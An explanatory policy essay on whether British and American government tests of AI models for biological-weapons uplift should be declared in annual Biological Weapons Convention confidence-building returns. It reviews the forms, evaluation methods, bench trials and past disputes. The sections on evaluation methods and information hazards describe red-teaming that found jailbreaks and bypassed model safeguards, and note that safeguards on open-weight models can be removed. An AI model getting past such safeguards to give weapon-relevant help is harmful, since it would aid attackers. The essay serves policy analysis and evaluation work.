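# Declaring government AI biological risk tests under the Biological Weapons Convention

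## Annual treaty declarations and government testing of AI for biological risk

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. Each year its members, called states parties, are supposed to send one another forms about their biological facilities and research. One form covers biodefense programs, meaning research and development to protect people, animals or plants against biological weapons. The British and American governments now do closely related work, testing whether AI models could help someone make or use a biological weapon. If a government institute ran such a test last year, the official who assembles the country's forms has until 15 April to decide whether to include it. The forms contain no mention of AI, and a careful official could defend either answer.

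### The treaty and the yearly exchange of forms

The ban has applied since 1975, according to Paxton and Yassif's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, and what it prohibits depends largely on purpose. A state may keep dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as testing a vaccine, but not for use in a weapon. Peaceful work and weapons work can look alike from outside the laboratory, and the treaty has no inspection system that could tell them apart.

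States parties responded with confidence-building measures (CBMs), forms they exchange each year. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), they agreed on the idea in 1986 at a review conference, a periodic meeting that can change the forms by consensus. They wanted to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Scientific and technical experts worked out the details in April 1987, and the 1991 review conference expanded the measures considerably. The six forms still in use cover biodefense, high-containment laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons or defense programs, and vaccine factories.

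A state's CBM return is its completed set of forms for one year. It covers the previous calendar year, and the current instructions, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *How to submit*, keep the deadline of 15 April, so a test carried out in 2026 would fall in the return due in April 2027. The return goes to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva, which posts it on a website that only states parties can open. If the sender objects to posting, the other states parties get it on paper or disc instead. The public sees a return only if the state publishes it, so a government can tell other governments about a program without telling the public. A state can also file late, or send what it has in April and the rest afterwards as an addendum, and many states file nothing.

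Officials sometimes describe the CBMs as voluntary and sometimes as obligatory, and there is a basis for both. The treaty text does not contain them, but the 1986 conference decided by consensus that states parties "are to implement" them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs concludes from those words that every state party is required to take part, though it adds that its own guide has no formal status and refers readers to the conferences' decisions. The duty therefore comes from a political decision that all states parties joined, not from an article of the treaty, and no inspectorate checks the returns against the facts. If a state leaves something out and other governments learn of it another way, the most likely consequence is that they will become suspicious.

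### What Form A, part 2 asks for

Part 2 of Form A in the annual declaration covers biodefense. Part 1 covers laboratories built to the highest containment standard, whatever their purpose. The 1991 conference said part 2 was meant to make national biodefense research and development more transparent, and it set out three sheets for that purpose.

On the first sheet, a state declares whether it has any national program of biological defense research and development, on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The sheet lists the work such programs do: prophylaxis (preventing disease, for instance with vaccines), studies of pathogenicity and virulence, diagnostic techniques, aerobiology (the behavior of microbes in air), detection, treatment, toxinology (the study of biological poisons), physical protection, decontamination and "other related research". It is debatable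 whether that last phrase covers AI testing. A state with no program is supposed to submit what the conference called a null report, an explicit statement that it has none, so that other governments can distinguish a denial from a blank answer. New Zealand did so in a return that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs adapted as a model for others.

A state that answers yes fills in the second sheet, which describes each program as a whole. The state gives the program's objectives, its principal activities in the listed areas, and its total funding and sources of funding. It also reports whether contractors, universities or other non-defense facilities do part of the work, what share of the funds they receive, and how they use that money. It includes a diagram of the program's organization and reporting lines.

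The third sheet covers a single facility, and the state completes one for every facility, governmental or not, that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to a program. Where a facility has several uses, only the biodefense portion counts. The sheet asks for:

- the name, address and geographical location;
- the floor area of laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4 (the higher the level, the more dangerous the organisms it can hold), and the total;
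- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian and then into scientists, engineers, technicians and administrators, with their scientific disciplines and the number of contractors;
- the sources of funding, with any share from the defense ministry, and the sums for research, development, and test and evaluation;
- the publication policy and a list of the past year's public papers;
- a short description of the biodefense work, including the microbes and toxins under study and any outdoor experiments with biological aerosols.

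A German example in the guide shows the level of detail. For 2011, the German defense ministry reported about €9.13 million of biodefense work and the health ministry about €5.9 million. The interior ministry reported €5,179 for two workshops on diagnostic tests. The sheet for the armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich lists 1,258 square meters of level 2 laboratory, 67 of level 3, none of level 4, and 65 staff. It also names the groups of viruses and bacteria that the institute works on and records that no outdoor aerosol studies took place. Much of this information applies only to laboratories that handle microbes, but the workshop entry suggests that even a very small activity outside the defense ministry can be declared on the second sheet.

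An official can declare only the work they have been told about. In its guide, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says the defense ministry will nearly always run any biodefense program, but it advises officials to also ask departments responsible for civil defense, counter-terrorism or homeland security, which may have their own. The guide includes specimen letters for health, agriculture, defense and legal authorities, and a general one. It has none specifically for a ministry of science or commerce, where a government may well have put its AI testers.

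### How governments test models for biological help

An AI biological evaluation tests whether a model can give help relevant to making or using a biological weapon. Most of these evaluations test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Evaluators care especially about uplift, which is how much adding the model to a person's other resources, such as a search engine and a library, improves their performance on a task.

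In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, does this work. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and people from the intelligence agencies. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It attacks companies' safeguards with their agreement and helps them fix the weaknesses it finds.

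The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center examine models before their release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can test for knowledge that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST did not mention biology in this announcement, but it is part of the center's job.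 The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the US government's plan has CAISI lead evaluations for national security risks together with agencies that have expertise in biological risks.

Evaluators have four main ways of testing. The cheapest is an examination, in which they put the same questions to the model and to human experts and compare the scores. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. Models overtook them in 2024, and the best models released by October 2025 beat the experts' score by up to 60%. In a longer variant, the model writes a complete laboratory procedure. An automated grader marks it out of ten, and a mark below five means that an essential component is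 missing. The institute also tested some of the procedures in a laboratory to check whether the marks were meaningful. Examinations are easy to repeat for each new model, but a high score is weak evidence that a person could carry out the work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make the same reservation about high scores on virology questions in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

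In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. Some of this work tests the model's safeguards and reveals little about its knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute looks for "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In every system it has tested, it has found a jailbreak that works across many kinds of request. It also compared safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Experts got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. The institute warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, since the answer can be wrong, or useless to a novice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation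 in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but without a comparison group it cannot show that access to the model makes people in general more capable.

Measuring how much a model helps people beyond what they can find online takes a controlled trial. The evaluators recruit people with a defined level of training and randomly assign them to a group with ordinary internet access or a group that also has the model. Everyone gets the same written task, and experts grade the results without knowing who had which tools. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, added a group that first planned alone and then revised its plans with the model, to separate help with starting from help with improving. In the UK AI Security Institute's own trial, people without a scientific background tried to write a workable virology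 procedure, and the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, it would imply that a little over half of the model group did.

Other trials on paper have found much less uplift. Gupta and colleagues' own study confirmed uplift for radiological weapons only, and they cite a RAND Corporation exercise, using models from the summer of 2023, that found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans. The tasks and models differ so much that these results do not really contradict each other, but the differences make it hard to speak of a single uplift from AI.

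The most expensive test has participants do the work by hand in a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute has run such studies internally. It reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may reflect differences between the participants as much as the model's help. It says it hopes to release more of these results. The institute has now used all four methods. The clearest public example of bench work by a US government laboratory is a small trial at Los Alamos.

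### The bench trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) is a pilot study of "real uplift", its term for an increase in an unskilled person's practical ability, as opposed to their knowledge, from using a model. All four authors work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US national laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. Two are in its biochemistry group, one is in its theoretical biology group, and the fourth works in both its National Security AI Office and its national security and defense program office. Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research budget and a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI provided access to its models, and two of its employees gave technical assistance.

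The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly divided them into two groups of five. Both groups had internet access, and one also had ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The researchers encouraged that group to use the model's "deep research" mode. All participants received the same reagents, equipment and task description, and had three days for the task, which was harmless and routine. They had to introduce a ready-made piece of DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, and make them produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. The researchers used a mass spectrometer to check for proinsulin. Participants worked separately under observation, and each had two attempts.

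| Stage reached | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the early difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow a colony to the right density and switch on production of the protein. One of the four remaining internet users managed it, against three of the five with ChatGPT. (The running text credits the internet group with one extra success on the second attempt. The table of individual results has two, and the stated total of three requires two.)

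The study had ten participants, too few to settle much. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference, three or more of the four first-attempt successes would fall in its group by chance about a quarter of the time. By the end, the number of people who had succeeded differed by only one between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical significance. They call the results consistent with uplift, and the data do not support a much stronger conclusion.

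The trial's design also made the groups harder to compare. An expert offered help to participants who got stuck, because the researchers wanted everyone to complete as much of the procedure as possible. A lone attacker would not have that help. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, since the internet users could mostly complete it with some help. The model was already old by the standards of late 2026, so officials cannot learn from the trial what current systems do.

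The researchers seem to have valued their observations more than their quantitative results. In preliminary sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that took in video and sound, and it often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based model seemed to fix this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that later studies record such behavior step by step. They also think bench trials take too long to repeat for every new model, and propose running a few large ones and using them to develop quicker tests that evaluators could apply to each release.

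A much larger trial without a government sponsor gives some idea of how far to trust the pilot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Nobody helped the participants with the science, including identifying the right materials. The group with AI could use leading models from three companies with the safety filters off. In that group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, although the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. A pooled analysis done afterward estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

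On this evidence, the models of 2024 and 2025 helped novices much more with writing and analysis than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature, though they also cite an analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people suppose. Neither trial covers models from 2026 or people with some laboratory training, who may well gain more than novices.

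### The resemblance to threat characterization

Biodefense has long included similar research, called threat characterization, which studies what an attacker could do with a biological agent or technique to help prepare defenses. Petro and Carus (2005) call it a critical component of national biodefense in the subtitle of *Biological threat characterization research*. The reasoning is that a government has to know which threats are serious before it can decide which vaccines, detectors and treatments to pay for.

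The main American site for such work is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), part of the Department of Homeland Security. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the center bases its threat characterization agenda primarily on a government assessment of bioterrorism risk and the knowledge gaps it reveals. Some of the work can look like weapons research. According to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), a 2004 slide presentation listed the acquisition, growth, modification, storage, packaging and dispersal of pathogens among the center's intended subjects, and the original plan was to classify all of it.

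An AI biological evaluation similarly estimates what an attacker could do, in this case with a chatbot, and the government uses the result to decide what defenses to demand or build. Romero-Severson and colleagues justify their trial by the need to prepare for threats to biosecurity, and they want every such study to start from an explicit threat model that describes the attacker, the motives and the resources. A risk analyst at NBACC would find that approach familiar. The need to guard the results would be familiar too, because a list of what a model can usefully explain, or of the tricks that make it explain, would interest an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

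The likeness has limits, which matter because the form asks about floor space and microbes. Question sets, red-teaming and written trials involve no biological agent, and the Los Alamos trial used a harmless one. Testers are usually examining a company's commercial product, and they share much of what they learn with the company so that it can improve its safeguards. The work also has no natural end. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, undertook a project to help the US Biological Threat Characterization Program decide when it had studied a threat enough to stop. Evaluators of AI models can hardly stop in that sense, because the next model may behave differently, so a government that declared this work would probably have something new to report every April.

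## The case for declaring the tests

When a government tests AI models for biological risks, other governments have to guess why. The case for declaring the tests rests largely on how often such guesses are wrong. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a peer-reviewed study of the 44 countries that have been suspected since 1915 of pursuing biological weapons. Twenty-three had or probably had a program, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

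A false suspicion can do harm, since a government that believes its rival has a weapons program may decide that it needs one too. States parties set up the CBMs to prevent what the 1986 conference called "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The arguments for openness about biodefense are mostly about laboratories, and many predate language models. Applying them to AI tests is therefore an inference, and it works better for some of the arguments than for others.

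### How the tests look from outside

A foreign intelligence analyst could learn a fair amount about British and American testing from public sources, including that the British institute employs people from the intelligence agencies and that the American center can use classified settings to test models without safeguards. This fits a defensive purpose, but it is also roughly what a state would do if it wanted to know how useful AI would be to its own weapons program.

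The treaty's reliance on purpose leaves that ambiguity in place. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends that approach on the ground that a definition based on intent can survive changes in technology. It nevertheless identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness. An innocent state likewise cannot prove that its intentions are good.

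Specialists have made this complaint about biodefense before. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel discussed the 2004 slides on the pathogen work planned at NBACC. They warned that such work could amount to weapons development under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly take it that way. Leonard had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Spertzel had inspected Iraq's biological program for the United Nations.

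The worry is stronger for some AI tests than for others. A set of examination questions would alarm few people. Expert red-teaming of a model without safeguards looks worse, because success would give the government weapon-relevant answers it did not have before. A classified bench trial would look worse still. A return that mentioned only the examinations would therefore leave out the work most likely to cause suspicion.

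### What a government gains by declaring first

Secret programs often come to light, so the realistic choice may be between telling other states now and having them find out later. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, argued in *Arms Control Today* in 2004 for more openness and closer oversight, because secretive threat characterization could frighten other states into the kind of work it was supposed to guard against. Declaring a program in the annual return lets a government explain it when other states first learn of it. If they first read about it in a newspaper, they will also know that the government hid it, and may reasonably suspect that it is hiding other things.

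A state that declares its own tests is also better placed to ask about other states' tests. In *3D BIO*, Lentzos (2015) proposed that states "declare, document and demonstrate" their compliance, and hoped that experience with on-site visits would eventually lead to a binding mechanism. Some states have to go first in such a scheme. The United States already asks others for fuller returns. The U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), says that consistent and complete returns from Iran might help to clarify what Iran is doing. In 2025 the United States also used a UN General Assembly committee to recruit countries to an American-led initiative that would use AI to monitor compliance with the treaty, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the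 Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. If the United States leaves its own work on AI and biology out of its returns while making these requests, other governments can easily point to the omission.

Declaring the tests would also make the government examine its own work. To fill in the form, an official has to ask each department what it did last year, and someone senior has to approve the answer on the country's behalf. The U.S. Department of State describes Pentagon groups that review the Pentagon's activities for compliance with arms control agreements. It also mentions an interagency review when a compliance issue arises, for instance because another state has raised one. Unless the Department of Commerce has its own arrangements, CAISI could test models for years before a treaty lawyer looked at the work.

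This last benefit does not depend on any other state reading or believing the return. That also weakens it as an argument for the form, because a government could order the internal review without declaring anything.

### What the New York Times reported in 2001

On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret American projects in the *New York Times*. In Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs, because it feared that such bomblets were for sale. The copies lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had a team build a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same unnoticed. The team produced only harmless microbes. In Jefferson, which was still a plan,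 the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified and check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Officials called all three projects defensive and consistent with the treaty. The United States had not declared Clear Vision or Bacchus in its annual returns, and it had little to declare yet about Jefferson. Clear Vision was the hardest to justify. The treaty allows microbes and toxins for protective purposes, but it separately bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes, with no explicit exception for defense. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether Clear Vision's bomblets were legal.

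Foreign governments reacted mildly, at least in public. No state party called a formal consultative meeting to question the United States, though any of them could have. The timing probably helped the United States, since the September 11 attacks came a week later and the anthrax letters soon after. Analysts were harsher. Elisa Harris, who had worked on nonproliferation for President Clinton's National Security Council, argued in the same newspaper two days after the story that the United States should not hide such research. Critics also connected the projects with the United States' rejection that July of a draft protocol that would have required states to declare more and accept visits.

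The episode best supports the argument about internal review. According to Miller and her colleagues, former senior officials admitted the agencies had coordinated the projects so poorly that even the White House did not know their full extent. Someone who had to compile a complete entry on biodefense would have had a reason to find out what all the projects were.

The bomblet case supports the argument about trust less firmly. The secrecy embarrassed the United States and gave later critics a standard example, but nobody knows how other states would have reacted if the American return had mentioned a model bomblet. They might have asked questions that the US government did not want to answer.

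Of the three projects, Bacchus most resembles an AI uplift trial. The Pentagon wanted to know how far people could get with goods on open sale, and the researchers at Los Alamos wanted to know how far novices could get with a commercial chatbot. Both groups used harmless microbes. The big difference is that Los Alamos published its trial, and the British and American institutes announce much of what they do. Their public work is very unlikely to cause a scandal like the one in 2001. Classified testing could cause one, so a government that wants the protection of having declared first would have to disclose at least that such testing exists.

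### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The second episode concerns work that the United States had not hidden. Since well before Russia invaded in February 2022, a Pentagon program had helped Ukraine improve its public health and veterinary laboratories and secure the pathogens in them. In March 2022, Russia told the UN Security Council that the laboratories were part of an American military biological program. The UN's head of disarmament replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and security threats* describes the allegations as part of a long-standing disinformation campaign about Western "biolabs", which Russia stepped up after the invasion and was still running in 2024.

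As part of its case, Russia objected that the United States and Ukraine had not reported the military-funded work in their annual returns, and it presented the omission as a sign of concealment. The United States answered that the laboratories belonged to Ukraine, that the work was peaceful cooperation on public health, and that it had described this assistance openly elsewhere. The U.S. Department of State maintains this position and says the country is transparent about its laboratory support under Article X, which encourages peaceful cooperation. On the American view, the work therefore did not belong on the biodefense form.

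Russia used both of the treaty's formal procedures. It called a consultative meeting, only the second in the treaty's history, held in Geneva in August and September 2022, which ended without consensus. It then complained to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of the Council's members investigate. On November 2, 2022, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The dispute continued at the treaty's review conference a few weeks later. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, delegates could not agree on how to record recent allegations of weapons-related research, so they did not complete the usual article-by-article review of the treaty.

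The benefit of a declaration seems real but modest. A fuller return would probably not have satisfied Moscow. Russia might even have quoted an entry on the biodefense form as an admission that the laboratories had a military purpose, and it could treat an entry on AI tests in the same way. But a declaration could have removed one accurate charge, that the work was missing from the form. That would have mattered most to governments with no strong view, which had to judge a technical dispute between two powers whose claims they could not check.

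It may be somewhat larger for AI tests. The United States had a respectable reason to leave out Ukrainian health laboratories, because it did not own them and they did not do biodefense. That reason would be harder to give for a test that American officials run in an American government building to protect Americans from biological attack.

### What Washington expects China to declare

In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the U.S. Department of State notes that China has submitted a return every year since 1989 but objects that the returns are incomplete. American officials believe that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and produced weapons at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao. China has never listed those sites or acknowledged the program. Its returns also omit research on marine toxins, although Chinese institutions identify, test and characterize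 what the department calls diverse families of potent toxins, and some of that research is for the military.

The department finds that China's military medical institutions did research in 2024 with potential weapons applications, and that this "raises concern" about compliance, but it does not declare a violation. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says instead that the country has consistently stood for the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction.

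The 2025 edition also mentions AI, and was the first to do so, according to The Washington Times (2025). The department judges that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. This is a weaker claim than the newspaper's report that China "is using artificial intelligence" in suspected weapons research. Any country with competent scientists and internet access has much the same capability, but the department placed the sentence about China under the heading "conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", next to the undeclared toxin research.

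American officials have thereby set a standard that others can apply to the United States. If merely being able to use public AI tools for such work counts as worrying conduct, a foreign ministry could say the same of a government whose specialists get biological help from unreleased models. If China ought to declare toxin research that may well have civilian uses, the United States will have trouble explaining why its AI tests are too remote from biodefense to mention. The department has not drawn this connection, and it would no doubt reply that the United States has had no offensive program to conceal since the treaty came into force. But China does not accept the American account of its past either, and the other states parties have to deal with both countries.

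The Chinese case is less encouraging about what reciprocity achieves. The United States publishes its own returns and has raised concerns about China's compliance in these reports since 1993, but China's returns still omit the information Washington asks about. A state that declares its AI tests would be in a stronger position to ask China about similar work, though there is little reason to expect that China would answer.

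### Whether an unverifiable declaration reassures anyone

A dishonest state can easily file a false return. North Korea submitted one in 1990 saying it had nothing to report, and has submitted none since. The U.S. Department of State believes the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and runs a dedicated offensive program. Russia has regularly written "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research, and the department says it has never revealed any of its defense ministry's biological sites. A skeptic may fairly ask why a British or American entry on AI should reassure anyone if the governments that cause the most concern can do this without penalty.

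Even honest returns may do little if nobody studies them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, lists too little analysis, low participation and doubts about completeness among the things that have limited the value of the returns.

Researchers at VERTIC, a London organization that studies treaty verification, and King's College London tested what the current CBM forms could reveal and found important practical gaps. They borrowed a method called acquisition path analysis from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use it to work out how a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the researchers invented biological weapons scenarios and mapped the steps in each, from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon.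 For each pathway, they listed the "observables", the signs that an outsider might detect, and assessed how well different monitoring and verification measures would pick them up. UNIDIR also concludes that states need this level of detail before they can compare proposed measures by the confidence they provide, how intrusive they are and what they cost.

The exercise covered biological weapons programs rather than AI evaluations, but it suggests that declarations of AI evaluations would be hard to verify. A weapons program has to obtain microbes, grow them and put them into something that will spread them. At each stage it may leave traces such as purchases, buildings, waste and staff with unusual vaccinations. An expert who questions a chatbot leaves a record on a server and perhaps an invoice. The record would look much the same whether the expert's employer wanted to improve the model's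 safeguards or to use its answers. A form that misses some signs of physical weapons work will do little to help other states check how many models an institute tested, how far the testers got, or what happened to the results.

Bench trials are a partial exception because they need a laboratory, reagents and participants. Tests of commercial models are another because they have witnesses outside the government, such as OpenAI in the Los Alamos trial. Other states can compare a declaration with what companies and institutes publish. This check fails when a government downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers, because no company need know about the test. It also fails when everyone involved agrees to keep a test secret.

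So the objection is largely correct about proof. Defenders of declarations reply that the aim was always to give other states a baseline they can question and compare with other evidence, not to provide proof. The International Science Council (2025) proposes a framework that treats verification as a process of judging compliance, without expecting a simple yes or no. Analysts would combine the CBMs with several other sources, including World Health Organization data. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, likewise describes layers that begin with declarations and proceed to consultation and, when necessary, on-site assessment. She cites a study by VERTIC and King's College London which concluded that no single measure can ensure compliance. In the early 1990s, government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and acknowledged that none would be enough alone,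 according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

The American compliance reports are good evidence that governments use returns as a baseline. In China's case, the department objects to the differences between the returns and what it knows from other sources. In Iran's case, it quotes an earlier return in which Iran denied having a biodefense program but mentioned "some defensive studies" on identification, decontamination, protection and treatment. An American official who wanted to know more about those studies could start from that return. If Iran had written nothing, the official would first have to establish that the studies existed.

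An entry on AI tests could work the same way. A state might declare that its institute examines commercial models, runs written trials and does bench work only with harmless organisms. If a scientific paper or an intelligence report later describes bench work with a dangerous pathogen, other states can point to the difference and ask for an explanation. A state that had declared nothing could answer that it never claimed otherwise. Declarations also provide some deterrence, because making a false statement to nearly every other government is riskier than leaving an entry blank.

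A baseline is useful only if the state will discuss it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials did not appear for a video meeting on American concerns in 2020, citing technical problems. It was the first time in four years that they had refused to meet, and The Washington Times (2022) reported a second refusal the next year. Russia called the formal consultation of 2022 and took part in it, but the meeting settled nothing. An AI entry is therefore likely to reassure governments that are already willing to ask and listen, including many with no AI testers of their own, and to have little effect on a determined adversary.

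The value of a declaration also depends on what the state includes in it. If the entry is only "evaluation of emerging technologies", a diplomat has nothing to ask about. A useful entry would include the organization responsible, its reasons for testing, the broad kinds of test it runs, whether any involve laboratory work, and whether part of the program is classified. The government could disclose all of this without publishing the test questions or the models' answers, which could help an attacker.

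## The case for keeping the tests out of the declarations

A government can have good reasons for keeping its AI tests out of the annual return even if the tests are entirely defensive. Besides the test questions and the models' answers, a cautious official might want to withhold the list of pathogens covered, the names of the companies that supplied models, or the fact that a civilian institute does work resembling biodefense. How much each of these matters depends on who reads the return. A terrorist group would most like to know which model to use and for what, while a hostile government can try the models itself and would learn more from what the testing country fears.

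The published arguments for this kind of caution come mostly from AI evaluation designers discussing what is safe to publish, and from the US government's 2001 objections to a far more demanding system of declarations and visits. Neither the designers nor the government was discussing an AI entry in a CBM return, so applying their arguments to one is again an inference.

### Results that would help an attacker

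An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, and tests for biological misuse produce hazardous information almost by design. Red-teamers who succeed have found a working way past a model's safeguards, and researchers who run a successful uplift trial learn which tasks novices do better with the model's help. Someone planning an attack would otherwise have to find this out by trial and error, without an expert to say whether an answer was right.

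The hazard lasts longer for some models than for others. If testers find a hole in the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can fix it, and has at least three months to do so before the return is due. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, users can remove the safeguards from such models. Most AI tools built for biology are also open-weight, and a survey cited in the report found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. A finding about what one of these tools can do would stay useful to an attacker for as long as people kept copies of the tool.

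The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists information hazards among the reasons it is hard to judge how much AI adds to biological risk. Testers report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them because they are sensitive. Governments often classify relevant data, particularly about how states use AI. A study of how AI helps with weapons development could also inadvertently violate national security rules or the BWC itself, so many researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

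This is good evidence that secrecy is normal in the field, but it is not a recommendation for more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the missing evidence as a gap that adds to an already large uncertainty. The legal worry is also an awkward argument against declarations. A government that feared one of its tests might breach the treaty would have a motive to leave it out, but other states parties would have an unusually strong claim to know about that test.

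The hazard is a strong reason not to publish detailed results, but a much weaker reason to leave the program out of the declarations, because the form has no field for results. Defenders of declarations can fairly say that the sheets in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) call for little more than a summary of the work. But the form's introduction records that states parties agreed to provide "detailed information" about their programs. A conscientious official could take that as a reason to write more than is safe, although no question on the sheets requires it.

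### What a list of tests reveals about a country's defenses

The national security objection would apply even if a return contained no results. A government chooses what to test partly based on what it fears. Suppose its testers spend a year on one family of viruses and never look at toxins. A foreign weapons planner might infer that the country has poor vaccines against those viruses, or that it has not thought much about toxins. Either inference could be wrong, but it would give the planner somewhere to start.

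The problem is worse when testers rely on intelligence. If they add a pathogen to their list because spies report that another state is working on it, and the pathogen then appears in the next return, that state may realize it has been discovered and may even work out how.

The US government made a broader version of this argument in Geneva on July 25, 2001. After six and a half years of talks, states parties had a draft protocol to the treaty that would have created legally binding declarations, visits to facilities and a new international organization. The American negotiator, Mahley (2001), explained in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* why the United States would not accept it. He said the country had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described, and therefore the most to lose. He also thought that if the drafters allowed exclusions from the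 declarations, a state with a weapons program could hide work in the excluded facilities, but that declarations broad enough to capture all biodefense would make the risk to sensitive information "truly unbearable".

Most of the other negotiators disagreed, or at least thought the risk worth taking. In *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims count statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved that favored using the draft as the basis for a protocol. James Leonard, the treaty's former negotiator, testified to Congress that completing the protocol would serve American interests and security despite its flaws. The Arms Control Association reports that Mahley, speaking for the United States, declined to endorse any continuation of the negotiations, even on a different draft.

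Much of Mahley's case does not apply to an entry on AI tests. He worried about what inspectors would see, but the CBMs do not involve inspectors. He also said that a complete list of relevant American facilities was impossible because there were thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. But few government institutes test AI models for biological risk, and an official could list them on a page. The United States was also already filing annual returns on its biodefense work, so it evidently believed it could disclose some things safely.

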